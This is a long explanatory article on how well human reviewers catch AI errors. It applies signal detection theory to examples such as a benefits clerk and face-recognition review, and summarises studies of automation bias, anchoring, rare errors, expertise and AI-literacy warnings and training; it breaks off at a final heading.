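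Training could aim at either sensitivity or criterion, so an organisation needs to know which one is the problem. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. This is usually because their criterion changes, so a remedy for declining sensitivity would fail. But if a clerk doesn't know that holiday pay is a one-off, being more suspicious won't help them interpret the payslip. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) adds that two ways of presenting AI support can produce equal accuracy while shifting people's criteria, which a test that measures only accuracy will miss.

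The formulas assume that both kinds of impression follow normal curves with the same spread. Yes-or-no answers alone aren't enough to check this. Edakoth and colleagues used a seven-point scale, which let them calculate a measure of sensitivity that doesn't require equal spreads. That measure also fell at the highest setting.

### When a review reduces errors

Suppose a face recognition system reports 10,000 matches, of which 100 are false. Reviewers who perform as the volunteers did at the highest setting reject about 79 of the false matches, but also 33% of the 9,900 true ones, or about 3,270. Only about one rejection in 42 is correct. The matches they accept are still more reliable than the original set, with about one in 320 false instead of one in 100.

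Whether that counts as an improvement depends on what happens after a rejection. The simplest case is the benefits office's, where each false alarm produces a wrong decision. If the AI is wrong in a share e of cases, the review removes e·k errors and adds (1 − e)·f new ones. It reduces the total only if

e·k > (1 − e)·f

which is the same as

e > f / (k + f)

For the clerk, the right-hand side is 0.10 / 0.70, or one in seven. This clerk's review reduces errors only if the AI is wrong in more than one case in seven, but the office's AI is wrong in one case in twenty. For the face reviewers at the highest setting, the AI would have to be wrong in more than about 29% of the matches it reports for review to help.

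A better AI therefore needs better reviewers. If its error rate falls from 20% to 5% and the clerk performs as before, the review goes from reducing errors to adding them. The clerk may also do worse than before, because the remaining errors could be the ones that are hard to spot, like the lookalikes at the highest security setting.

The clerk could make fewer changes. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that the best criterion depends on how common the thing to be detected is, on the person's sensitivity, and on the costs and benefits of each outcome. When a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad, the best criterion is

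c = ln[(1 − e) / e] / d′

With an error rate of 5% and the clerk's d′ of about 1.5, this gives a c of about 1.9, so the clerk should change a recommendation only when it looks glaringly wrong. The clerk would then catch about 12% of the AI's errors and wrongly change about 0.4% of its correct recommendations. In 1,000 claims, the office would make about 47 wrong decisions instead of the AI's 50, so rarely intervening would avoid making things worse but would help only a little. A clerk with a d′ of 3 who used the best criterion could reduce the 50 errors to about 21. These numbers are rough because they depend on the far ends of the normal curves, where the theory's assumptions matter most.

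### Why knowing the subject matters

How well reviewers can tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones depends partly on whether they could get the answer right by themselves. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements, by people ranging from online volunteers to dermatologists. The AI was right 77% of the time. People switched to its answer in only 34% of the cases where it correctly contradicted them, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of the cases where it wrongly contradicted them. They mostly stuck to their first answer, whether or not the AI was right, and those who were more accurate on their own were not consistently more selective about its advice.

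Berger and colleagues use a simple model in which people keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it. In this model, when there are only two possible answers, the catch rate is the chance that a reviewer is right on their own, multiplied by the chance that they then keep their answer despite the AI's wrong advice. The false alarm rate is the chance that they are wrong on their own, multiplied by the chance that they then keep their answer despite the AI's correct advice.

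In one of the datasets, people had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People working alone were right 51% of the time, and the AI was right 87% of the time. If they kept their own answer when the AI disagreed as often as the average person across the ten datasets, they would catch about 41% of its errors and wrongly overrule about 32% of its correct answers. Their review would reduce errors only if the AI were wrong in more than 44% of cases, and it was wrong in 13%. A reviewer who was just as likely to keep their own answer, but was right 90% of the time alone, would improve on any AI that was wrong in more than about 8% of cases.

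People and the AI often go wrong on the same cases, so this calculation, which assumes they go wrong on different ones, overstates how well the reviewer does. In disputed cases where the AI was wrong, a second person who hadn't seen its answer disagreed with it only 47% of the time.

Most people can compare faces without training, so face recognition suits untrained reviewers in that respect. A new benefits clerk has no comparable skill with payslips and has to learn the income rules first.

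### When one mistake is worse than the other

So far, every wrong decision has counted the same. If accepting an AI error is w times as bad as rejecting a correct output, the review is worthwhile when

w·e·k > (1 − e)·f

In the example with 10,000 matches, w would have to be at least 41, because the reviewers reject about 41 true matches for every false one they catch. It could easily be that high at an airport gate, where a traveller whose true match is rejected spends a few minutes at a staffed desk, while accepting a false match could let someone through on another person's passport. In a police investigation, rejecting a true match may lose a lead, and accepting a false one may get an innocent person arrested. People will disagree about how to weigh these harms, but an agency that uses reviewers like these is in effect treating one wrongful arrest as at least as bad as 41 lost leads.

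The clerk's case is more complicated because the benefit of a catch and the harm of a false alarm both depend on what the AI recommends. Suppose that wrongly refusing a claimant is five times as bad as wrongly paying one. When the AI recommends refusal, a catch prevents the more serious mistake and a false alarm causes the lesser one, so the clerk's review is worthwhile if more than about 3% of those recommendations are wrong. When the AI recommends payment, a false alarm causes the more serious mistake, so the review is worthwhile only if more than about 45% are wrong. If 5% of each kind of recommendation are wrong, the office should have this clerk review refusals but not payments.

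*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) reaches a related conclusion even when different errors are equally serious. A person working with an automated detector should use one criterion when it has raised an alert and another when it hasn't, because the alert is itself evidence. An instruction to "check everything equally carefully" doesn't tell the clerk how to set these criteria.

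### People who did the AI's job again

In these formulas, the reviewer looks at an output and decides whether to reject it. People new to the role may understand it differently. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 12 students and researchers in psychology and computer science. All had graded students' work before, but they had hardly ever used AI support for it.

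The participants received two exercises with 41 answers each, a sample solution, and the points that OpenAI's o4-mini model had awarded. They had 20 minutes to check the grading, or about 15 seconds per answer. The researchers told them that university rules required a person to oversee the system, and asked them to think about how they would approach the task in future.

Most of the reviewers started by grading every answer themselves and comparing their points with the AI's. They found this slow and frustrating, and many felt the AI had only given them extra work. One psychologist knew the job was to oversee the AI, but said the layout of the answers brought back old grading habits.

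Grading an answer before looking at the AI's points was a reasonable way to start, because it gives the reviewer an independent opinion to compare with them. Berger and colleagues' model shows how much depends on that opinion being right. But this method takes at least as long as grading without the AI, and nobody can do it properly for 82 answers in 20 minutes. The workshops didn't measure how many errors the participants caught, so they can't show whether regrading worked better than the alternatives.

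Afterwards, the participants suggested checking only some of the tests, by looking at zero and full marks, at unusual answers (where they expected the AI to do worse), or at students it had narrowly failed. One participant looked for points the AI had wrongly awarded and felt bad about lowering students' marks. Another in the same group looked for students who might fail because of an AI error, and found the work more satisfying. This participant reasoned that too many points don't hurt a student, in effect treating too few points as the worse mistake. The instructions didn't specify which mistake mattered more to the university.

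## Why do reviewers miss errors once they see the AI's answer?

The volunteers who compared faces never saw the algorithm's answer, but most reviewers, like the benefits clerk, see the AI's answer before forming their own. Seeing it first affects their judgement in several ways, some of which help when the AI is right.

### The answer becomes the starting point

Without a recommendation, the clerk would have to work out how much the claimant earns. When the screen recommends refusal because income is above the limit, the clerk may be tempted to check only whether the payslip supports that. Holiday pay puts the payslip over the limit, so the clerk approves the refusal. Psychologists call the pull of an initial answer anchoring.

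Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, measured this pull by comparing people's judgements with and without an AI's answer. First, 47 trained tutors and 48 crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) took a short training module on what makes praise for a student effective. They then judged 100 examples of praise, 20 without help and 80 with an answer from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Some of these answers came with written reasons or highlighted phrases. The researchers arranged for GPT-4 to be wrong about one example in five.

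| Share of judgements that were wrong | Tutors | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, people working alone | 52% | 54% |
| AI wrong, people saw its verdict | 66% | 76% |
| AI wrong, people saw its verdict and reasons | 75% | 80% |
| AI right, people working alone | 25% | 22% |
| AI right, people saw its verdict | 21% | 13% |
| AI right, people saw its verdict and reasons | 16% | 12% |

People who judged without seeing the AI's answer also misjudged about half of the cases it got wrong, so anchoring can't explain every error that reviewers missed. Seeing a wrong verdict raised the error rate by about 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for crowdworkers. Anchoring also improved their judgements when the AI was right, which was four times as often as it was wrong, and overall accuracy rose slightly in both groups.

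The written reasons made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. People spent about ten to twelve seconds on each example when they saw reasons, compared with six or seven when they saw only the verdict, so they presumably read the reasons. But this didn't help them tell good verdicts from bad ones. The line of reasons on the benefits clerk's screen could have the same effect.

Much of the influence on reviewers may come from seeing any answer at all, whoever gave it. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 young members of the public to decide whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants answered, received advice from what they believed was an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Cadets switched in 6.5% of cases after advice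 from the algorithm and 6.1% after advice from the analyst. The public's rates were 12.1% and 11.1%. Both differences could be due to chance, although the kind of advice did matter in the full sample of 9,000 adults from which the 702 came.

Teachers corrected a wrong mark less accurately when they thought it came from an AI, but only when the mark was too harsh. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which more than 1,300 Greek teachers reviewed student work with a deliberately wrong score. The researchers told some teachers that a person had given the score and others that an AI had, then measured the gap between each teacher's revised mark and an objective rating. When the score was too harsh, this gap was 22% larger for teachers who thought an AI had given the score. When the score was too lenient, the stated source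 made no detectable difference.

The 22% is a relative difference, so if revised marks stayed five points away from the fair mark under the human label, they would stay about six points away under the AI label. Megalokonomou's explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence". The experiment gives this some support, since teachers' beliefs about the algorithm's ability and responsibility accounted statistically for over half of the effect. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself, because the researchers randomly assigned the labels but not the beliefs. If benefits clerks react similarly, they will be most reluctant to correct wrongful refusals, which do claimants the most harm.

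### Checking less after a run of correct answers

A clerk who has just read forty correct recommendations has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua tested whether people put in less effort when they work with a better AI. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés, gave some of the recruiters algorithmic recommendations, and randomly varied the algorithm's quality. Recruiters with the better AI assessed applications less accurately than those with the worse one. They spent less time on each résumé and were more likely to pick the AI's candidate automatically. Those with the worse AI learned how to work with it and improved.

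This can't hold at every level of quality, since a recruiter who always follows a nearly perfect AI will be nearly perfect too. But it fits a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite. The review found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

The form of the help may also matter. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared chatbots that gave people instructions for a task, the answer, or both. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, a 2026 article on government use of AI, Spatola writes that direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. The benefits office's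 screen gives the clerk an answer but no method for reaching one, which is the format that worries Spatola.

In a much larger experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) found no sign that a good start makes people careless. 2,784 US crowdworkers checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables in turn and marked the figure given with each as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the "AI" figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

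They varied three conditions at random:

- The figures for the first three tables were either all correct or all wrong.
- Participants who marked a figure as wrong either had to type in the correct one or did not.
- Half of the participants heard that the most accurate tenth would earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of the standard £1.95.

Everyone then saw the same seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure. Participants did about as well on these whether their first three figures had been correct or wrong. The bonus made no meaningful difference either. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been doing their best, or that the bonus was too small or seemed out of reach.

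However, three correct answers are a very short run, and more than half of the later figures were wrong, so anyone who had relaxed would soon have come across an error. The experiment shows that a first impression fades quickly, but not what happens to a clerk who sees 19 right recommendations for every wrong one, month after month.

There is little evidence on longer-term effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, cites a study of doctors performing colonoscopies before and after they began using AI routinely. In procedures done without AI, their detection rate for adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) fell from 28.4% before routine use to 22.4% after. The doctors may have lost skill or the habit of looking carefully, but because the study only compared the two periods, other changes over that time could also explain the drop.

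### Rare errors

Rare errors are also harder to catch, and this has little to do with effort. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for a target among other objects on a screen. Participants missed a larger share of the targets when few screens contained one. Reviewers of an accurate AI are in the same position, because most of the files they open contain no errors.

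Signal detection theory predicts something similar even for a reviewer who stays fully alert, because the best criterion depends on how common errors are. The table shows how a reviewer with the clerk's d′ of about 1.5 would perform using the best criterion for each error rate, if both kinds of mistake count equally.

| Share of AI outputs that are wrong | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
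| One in two | 78% | 22% |
| One in five | 45% | 5% |
| One in twenty | 12% | 0.4% |

This reviewer's skill and attention are the same in every row, so a low catch rate doesn't prove that a clerk is lazy, and telling the clerk to concentrate may be the wrong response. A low catch rate could still be bad for claimants. Clerks can learn from experience how rare errors are, but someone has to tell them which mistake the office considers worse.

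Most experiments therefore probably overstate how well reviewers catch errors. In Chen and colleagues' study, one verdict in five was wrong, and four of the seven figures that Beck and colleagues scored were wrong. An office whose AI errs once in twenty cases should expect its staff to catch a smaller share of equally difficult errors than reviewers did in these studies.

### From doubt to correction

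A reviewer may suspect an error and still let it through, especially if correcting it is more work than approving it. In *Bias in the Loop*, participants who had to type in the correct figure marked fewer figures as wrong than those who only had to click. Participants were assigned to these groups at random, so both groups should have had much the same suspicions, and some people evidently dropped theirs to avoid the typing.

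Many of those suspicions were mistaken. The people who had to type missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, and their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. The difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues took account of participants' characteristics and the time they spent. Having to type seems to have made people more inclined to approve, without making them better or worse at telling errors from correct answers. If the benefits clerk can approve a refusal with one click but has to write a paragraph to overturn it, the office has made the clerk more inclined to approve refusals, which hurts claimants.

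*EduPanel* (2026) looks at first like stronger evidence that people don't act on their doubts. Dong, Lin and Lee asked 12 experts with teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts first scored the videos alone, then saw an AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. They knew the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had planted errors by changing some of its scores by at least two points on a five-point scale.

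The experts disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors that the study counted, and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. That gives a d′ of about 1.1, a little below the clerk's. They caught 29% of errors when the score was two points off and 55% when it was four points off. Yet they revised only 21% of their ratings where there was a planted error, hardly more than the 17% where the AI was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a problem without changing their own ratings.

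But when the AI's score was wrong, doing nothing was often the correct response, because the expert's own score might already be right and stood unless they changed it. In the benefits office, the AI's recommendation stands unless the clerk changes it, so doing nothing lets the error through. The Polish job centres, where staff rarely overrode a profiling system that most centres wanted changed, are a better example of people doubting a system without correcting it.

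### Does expertise solve the problem?

Experience seems to help reviewers catch an AI's errors, but not reliably. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The sample was small, and these figures don't show how well the radiologists would have done unaided. Still, even the most experienced group, with years of training in the task, misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

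Later findings are mixed on whether experience protects people. In Goulas and colleagues' experiment, the AI label made even professional teachers worse at correcting harsh scores on student work. According to Monash Business School, younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI score. Being older seems to have helped, while being more qualified seems to have made things worse. In Dell'Acqua's study, the more experienced recruiters drove the decline in accuracy with better AI, whereas experience helped the radiologists in Dratsch's study.

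One kind of expertise that clearly ought to matter is knowing the rules that make an answer right. The crowdworkers in *Bias in the Loop* caught 82% of figures with a typo, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that took an understanding of emissions reporting rules to spot. In one table the AI's figure was correct, but recognising this took knowledge of how companies account for electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

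#### Tutors and crowdworkers

Chen and colleagues describe their tutors as experts and their crowdworkers as novices. Across the four versions of the screen that showed the AI's verdict, the tutors caught about 30% of its errors and rejected about 18% of its correct verdicts, compared with about 20% and about 11% for the crowdworkers. It may be too simple to conclude that the experts thought for themselves while the novices did as they were told.

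However, the signal detection formulas give both groups the same d′, about 0.4, when applied to these averages. The tutors rejected more of the AI's verdicts, both good and bad, but were no better at telling the good from the bad. Without the AI, the tutors judged 70% of the examples correctly and the crowdworkers 71%, so training as tutors gave them no advantage in judging praise over people who had done only the short module. The study therefore provides little evidence about reviewers who are better at the task. The tutors were also younger, averaging 22 years old to the crowdworkers' 39, which could account for some of the difference in how readily the two groups disagreed with the AI.

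#### Cadets and the public

The West Point study's results are more encouraging. Cadets switched to wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, compared with 9.0% for the public. Kahn and colleagues estimate that the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% in trials where the advice was wrong.

The public sample was also young and university-educated, but the groups differed in many other ways. Cadets had passed a selective admissions process, were mostly men, and could expect to make decisions like these in their careers. They took part in 2025, while the public sample came from nine countries and took part in 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot. Cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the aircraft in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public. The public's score was about what they would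 have got by guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to keep their first answer.

The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and knowledge of it. They think West Point's training in decision-making and AI is a likely reason, but accept that they can't prove it. Knowledge and experience of AI did not predict which participants followed wrong advice once the analysis allowed for whether they were cadets, which counts somewhat against the AI part of that explanation.

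Comparisons like these can't separate the effect of what people learned from differences that existed beforehand. Experts have chosen their field, and someone has usually selected them for it. They may also be more confident, have more to lose from a mistake, or understand the task better before the AI is involved. Sending clerks on a West Point course therefore wouldn't necessarily make them perform like West Point cadets.

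#### Choosing sceptics

If expertise isn't enough, an organisation might try to pick reviewers who distrust AI. In a paper whose final version was published in April 2026, Beck and colleagues found that attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. They had surveyed just under half of the participants a week before the task. Sceptics missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, while people who liked AI were more likely to accept wrong figures.

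But sceptics also rejected more of the correct figures. This did little harm to their scores because four of the experiment's seven figures were wrong, so rejecting them all would have been right more often than accepting them all. The results don't show that sceptics were better at telling right figures from wrong ones. If an office's AI is wrong only one time in twenty, hiring sceptics might mainly lead to more false alarms.

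### Rejecting answers that were right

Under-reliance on the AI can reduce accuracy as much as missing its errors does, or more, though research on reviewers concentrates on the missed errors. In 100 judgements with the AI's verdict on screen, Chen and colleagues' tutors would on average have corrected about six of its errors and introduced about 14 new ones. The crowdworkers would have corrected four and introduced nine. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had accepted every verdict, although they would then have caught none of the AI's errors.

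Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets were no better than the public at taking correct advice. The cadets rejected it in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures are hard to interpret because the study counts anyone who didn't switch to the correct answer as rejecting it, and the number of trials suggests that this includes people who had already given that answer. If so, the real rates were lower, and the similar totals could hide a difference between the groups. Kahn and colleagues also cite a combat example, the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

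Doctors may also fail to benefit from good advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. The doctors were consulting a chatbot rather than approving its decisions, so some may never have obtained the answer the model gave when tested alone. Others may have seen a good answer and preferred their own.

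Experts sometimes need an AI to point out what they missed. One of the videos in *EduPanel* placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored it without the AI, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI flagged the mistake. On scores that the researchers hadn't altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's assessment. Some of that improvement may come from practice or from looking at the videos again, since no group rescored them without the AI.

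The best evidence that people can gain from an AI's answers is a Swedish breast-screening trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading or reading with AI support. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it, and their reading workload fell by 44%. This is compatible with Dratsch's results, because if an AI is usually right, following it more often can improve the average even when radiologists do much worse on the cases it gets wrong. For this reason, AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* warns against judging such collaborations by average performance. A hospital that measured only its overall detection rate would see the improvement and might never look separately at the women whose cancers the AI had missed.

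## Do warnings and general AI courses help?

The benefits clerk's briefing did not cover how AI systems go wrong. The cheapest remedy would be an on-screen warning that the AI can make mistakes. For a little more, the office could have clerks spend five minutes reading about why those mistakes happen. It could also send them on an AI literacy course lasting several hours. The EU's legal duty to support AI literacy gives employers another reason to buy one.

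A warning is meant to get the clerk to open the file instead of relying on the recommendation. A short lesson is meant to correct mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that a fluent, confident answer is probably right. A course adds practice in questioning an AI and checking its output. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the general hope that people who understand what AI systems can and can't do will make better decisions about when to rely on them.

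### Suspicion or discrimination?

A clerk who reads that AI systems make mistakes doesn't know from this which recommendations are wrong. The simplest response is to distrust all of them a little more, which makes the clerk more likely to reject any recommendation but no better at telling the right ones from the wrong ones.

A warning can improve sensitivity only if it gets the clerk to look at evidence they would otherwise have skipped, and the clerk understands that evidence.

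Telling the two effects apart requires both the catch rate and the false alarm rate, but some of the evidence for AI literacy covers only how often people agree with the AI. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) cites a study of clinicians choosing treatments. Those who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose the treatment the AI recommended than those who were "extremely familiar" with it. This doesn't show that training would help, because disagreeing with an AI is only useful when it is wrong, and the clinicians who knew more about machine learning may have differed from the others in many other ways.

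### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants played the part of doctors. They looked at pictures of tissue containing dark and light cells and decided whether each patient had an invented disease. For some participants, a majority of dark cells meant disease, and for the others a majority of light cells did.

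A simulated AI labelled 60 samples as positive or negative. It mislabelled ten, all with the same 60:40 mix of colours. The experimenters then told participants that the AI was switched off and had them judge another 25 samples alone. This tested whether people had picked up the AI's mistake as a habit, as participants had in the experimenters' earlier study, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023).

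The first experiment had 175 university students in three groups. One group read that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong", another that 80% were correct, and the third got no figure. The other two experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, used a general warning. Groups with AI support read that such systems can help to reduce human error, and the warned groups also read that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The third experiment added a group that read the warning but had no AI support.

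| Share of samples people misjudged | AI wrong | AI right, equally close mix | Same mix as first column, after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Experiment 1, told "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Experiment 1, no figure | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| Experiment 2, warned | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| Experiment 2, not warned | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| Experiment 3, warned | 32% | 5% | 15% |
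| Experiment 3, not warned | 35% | 3% | 24% |
| Experiment 3, never had the AI | 4% | 13% | 6% |

In the second experiment, the warning led people to accept far fewer wrong labels without rejecting more of the correct ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart. The effect was modest compared with the differences between individuals. Its partial eta squared was 0.039, which means the warning accounted for about 4% of the variation in errors that other measured factors did not explain.

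The first experiment had a similar effect size (0.043), but only the "20% wrong" group and the group with no figure differed reliably, and only in the second half of the AI phase. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising the AI's errors works better than emphasising its accuracy, but the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups didn't differ reliably from each other.

The third experiment used the same warning as the second, and it hardly helped while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute still see a lasting benefit, because once the AI was off, the warned group no longer did reliably worse than people who had never had its help, while the unwarned group did. But an effect of the warning would show up as a difference between the warned and unwarned groups, and there was no reliable difference between them.

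Averaging the second and third experiments gives a fairer picture than either alone. With the AI on, warned participants misjudged about 24% of the samples it got wrong, compared with 32% for unwarned participants. After it was turned off, the figures were about 14% and 26%. The warning may do more to stop people from learning to repeat an AI's mistakes than to stop them from accepting those mistakes at the time. For a clerk who always has the recommendation on screen, the relevant benefit is the smaller one, measured with the AI on.

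The task was also unusually favourable to warnings. People working without the AI misjudged only 4% of the samples it mislabelled for other participants, so almost anyone who looked properly could see the right answer. Many participants noticed the AI's errors and still followed it. In the first experiment, the group given no figure estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, which was closer to the true 17% than the other two groups' estimates, but that group accepted the most wrong labels.

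Telling people to be sceptical can also backfire. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) gave people advice on classifying images and made the advice worse during part of the experiment. They told some participants to remain sceptical and review each piece of advice, and gave others neutral instructions. The call for scepticism did not improve performance and tended to worsen it, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a summary from the pair's research centre, TRR 318.

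#### Checking more, choosing no better

A warning can make people check more without improving their decisions. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked 93 people, most of them psychology students, to act as recruiters. Participants chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The researchers had planted three errors in the ratings for each job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title the system hadn't recognised.

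One group read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. For the first job, this group opened an average of 15 pages of detail about applicants' education, abilities and personality, compared with eight for the control group. Yet it chose 4.4 of the five best applicants, against 4.1 for the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. For the second job, the warned group chose 4.4 and the control group 4.5. (A third group, whose members read that they were legally responsible for the decision, didn't check reliably more than the control group either.)

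The test isolated participants' ability to tell good applicants from bad ones. Because everyone had to choose exactly five applicants, being more suspicious of the dashboard in general couldn't raise or lower anyone's score. But both groups scored near the maximum, which left little room for improvement. People who checked more did choose better on average, but this doesn't show that checking caused the better choices, since more capable or motivated participants may have done both.

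One reason extra checking may not have helped is that people were told to check but not where the errors were likely to be. In the second job, the warned group spent about twice as long as the control group reading transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot, but the planted errors could be found only on the pages about applicants' backgrounds.

Explaining automation bias to people may work better than just telling them to check. Kupfer and colleagues describe an older flight simulation study in which some participants learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system's output. They did better than participants who were only told to verify it.

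### A few minutes of reading

Puppart and Aru tested a short lesson on 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. Half read about how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. The others read only a general introduction that described ChatGPT's strengths. The full lesson took an average of 4.3 minutes to read and the introduction 0.9 minutes.

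The pupils then tried eight maths puzzles, each shown with a real ChatGPT answer. Half of these answers were wrong. For each puzzle, pupils either used ChatGPT's answer or picked a different one from four options.

| | Full lesson | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Correct answers rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |

The small drop in accepted errors could easily be chance, but the rise in rejected correct answers was statistically significant. The signal detection formulas, applied to these averages, give a d′ of about 0.4 for pupils who read the full lesson and 0.7 for the others. There were too few pupils and puzzles to prove that the lesson made pupils worse at judging the answers, but there is no sign that it made them better. The lean towards accepting (c) fell from about 0.5 to 0.15, which is consistent with the lesson making pupils more suspicious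 of answers in general.

Puppart and Aru doubt this explanation, because a general aversion to ChatGPT should also have led pupils to accept fewer wrong answers. The share of wrong answers they accepted did fall, by about seven percentage points, but a study of 36 pupils is too small to show whether the fall was real. Suspicion still seems the simplest explanation, since pupils who took longer to decide rejected more of the correct answers as well as more of the wrong ones.

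Pupils also often failed to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. Across both groups, they found it in 22 of 69 cases, or about one in three. Guessing among the four options would have succeeded one time in four. Many pupils evidently sensed that something was wrong but couldn't solve the puzzle.

A change like this would do a lot of damage in the benefits office, where only one recommendation in 20 is wrong. If the clerks' rates of rejecting wrong and correct recommendations shifted as much as the pupils' did, the clerks would catch about four more errors in every 1,000 claims but reject about 170 more correct recommendations.

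Other short lessons have had better results. Puppart and Aru report that Morrill and Noetel (2023) gave people a five-minute text on AI and found that it reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, as would be expected if people had become better at telling good AI advice from bad. They also note that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems and that people may trust a real chatbot differently. Puppart and Aru's study is too small to overturn the earlier result, so the conflict remains unresolved.

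The content of a lesson may matter more than its length. Before their 2022 study on teaching laypeople about machine learning, Chiang and Yin tested a short text warning that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar kinds of data. Puppart and Aru report that this text reduced over-reliance. That doesn't show whether people also rejected more good advice, but the text did give them a clue about which cases to distrust. With such a warning, a clerk who can recognise an unusual claim could question the AI's advice on that claim without becoming more suspicious of its advice on others.

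### Courses of several hours

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop on French pupils aged about 13 to 15. The pupils learned how chatbots produce text and why their answers can be wrong, then practised improving requests to a chatbot and judging its replies. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who hadn't attended used a chatbot to solve six science problems.

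Each problem came with a suggested request to the chatbot. Half of these requests left out important information, so they would probably produce a poor answer. Pupils from the workshop rejected 48% of the weak requests, compared with 33% for the control group. They also rejected slightly more of the good ones, 26% against 21%, though this difference could be chance. Average d′, which measures how well pupils told weak requests from good ones, was 0.53 for the workshop group and 0.28 for the control group, but this difference could be chance too.

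The workshop seems to have had more effect on what pupils did next. Among those who had accepted a weak request, 59% of the workshop group's attempts included a follow-up question, compared with 28% of the control group's. The workshop group's opinions on whether the chatbot's answer was correct also matched the quality of the request more closely. When control pupils replaced a good request with their own, their final answers got worse. This didn't happen in the workshop group, so its false alarms did less harm. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on their doubts.

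The workshop group scored 11.4 out of 20 on the problems and the control group 10.3. Timetables determined which classes attended, so the groups may have differed in science ability from the start. Judging a request before sending it also differs from reviewing a finished decision, although judging the reply is more similar.

#### Doctors with 20 hours of training

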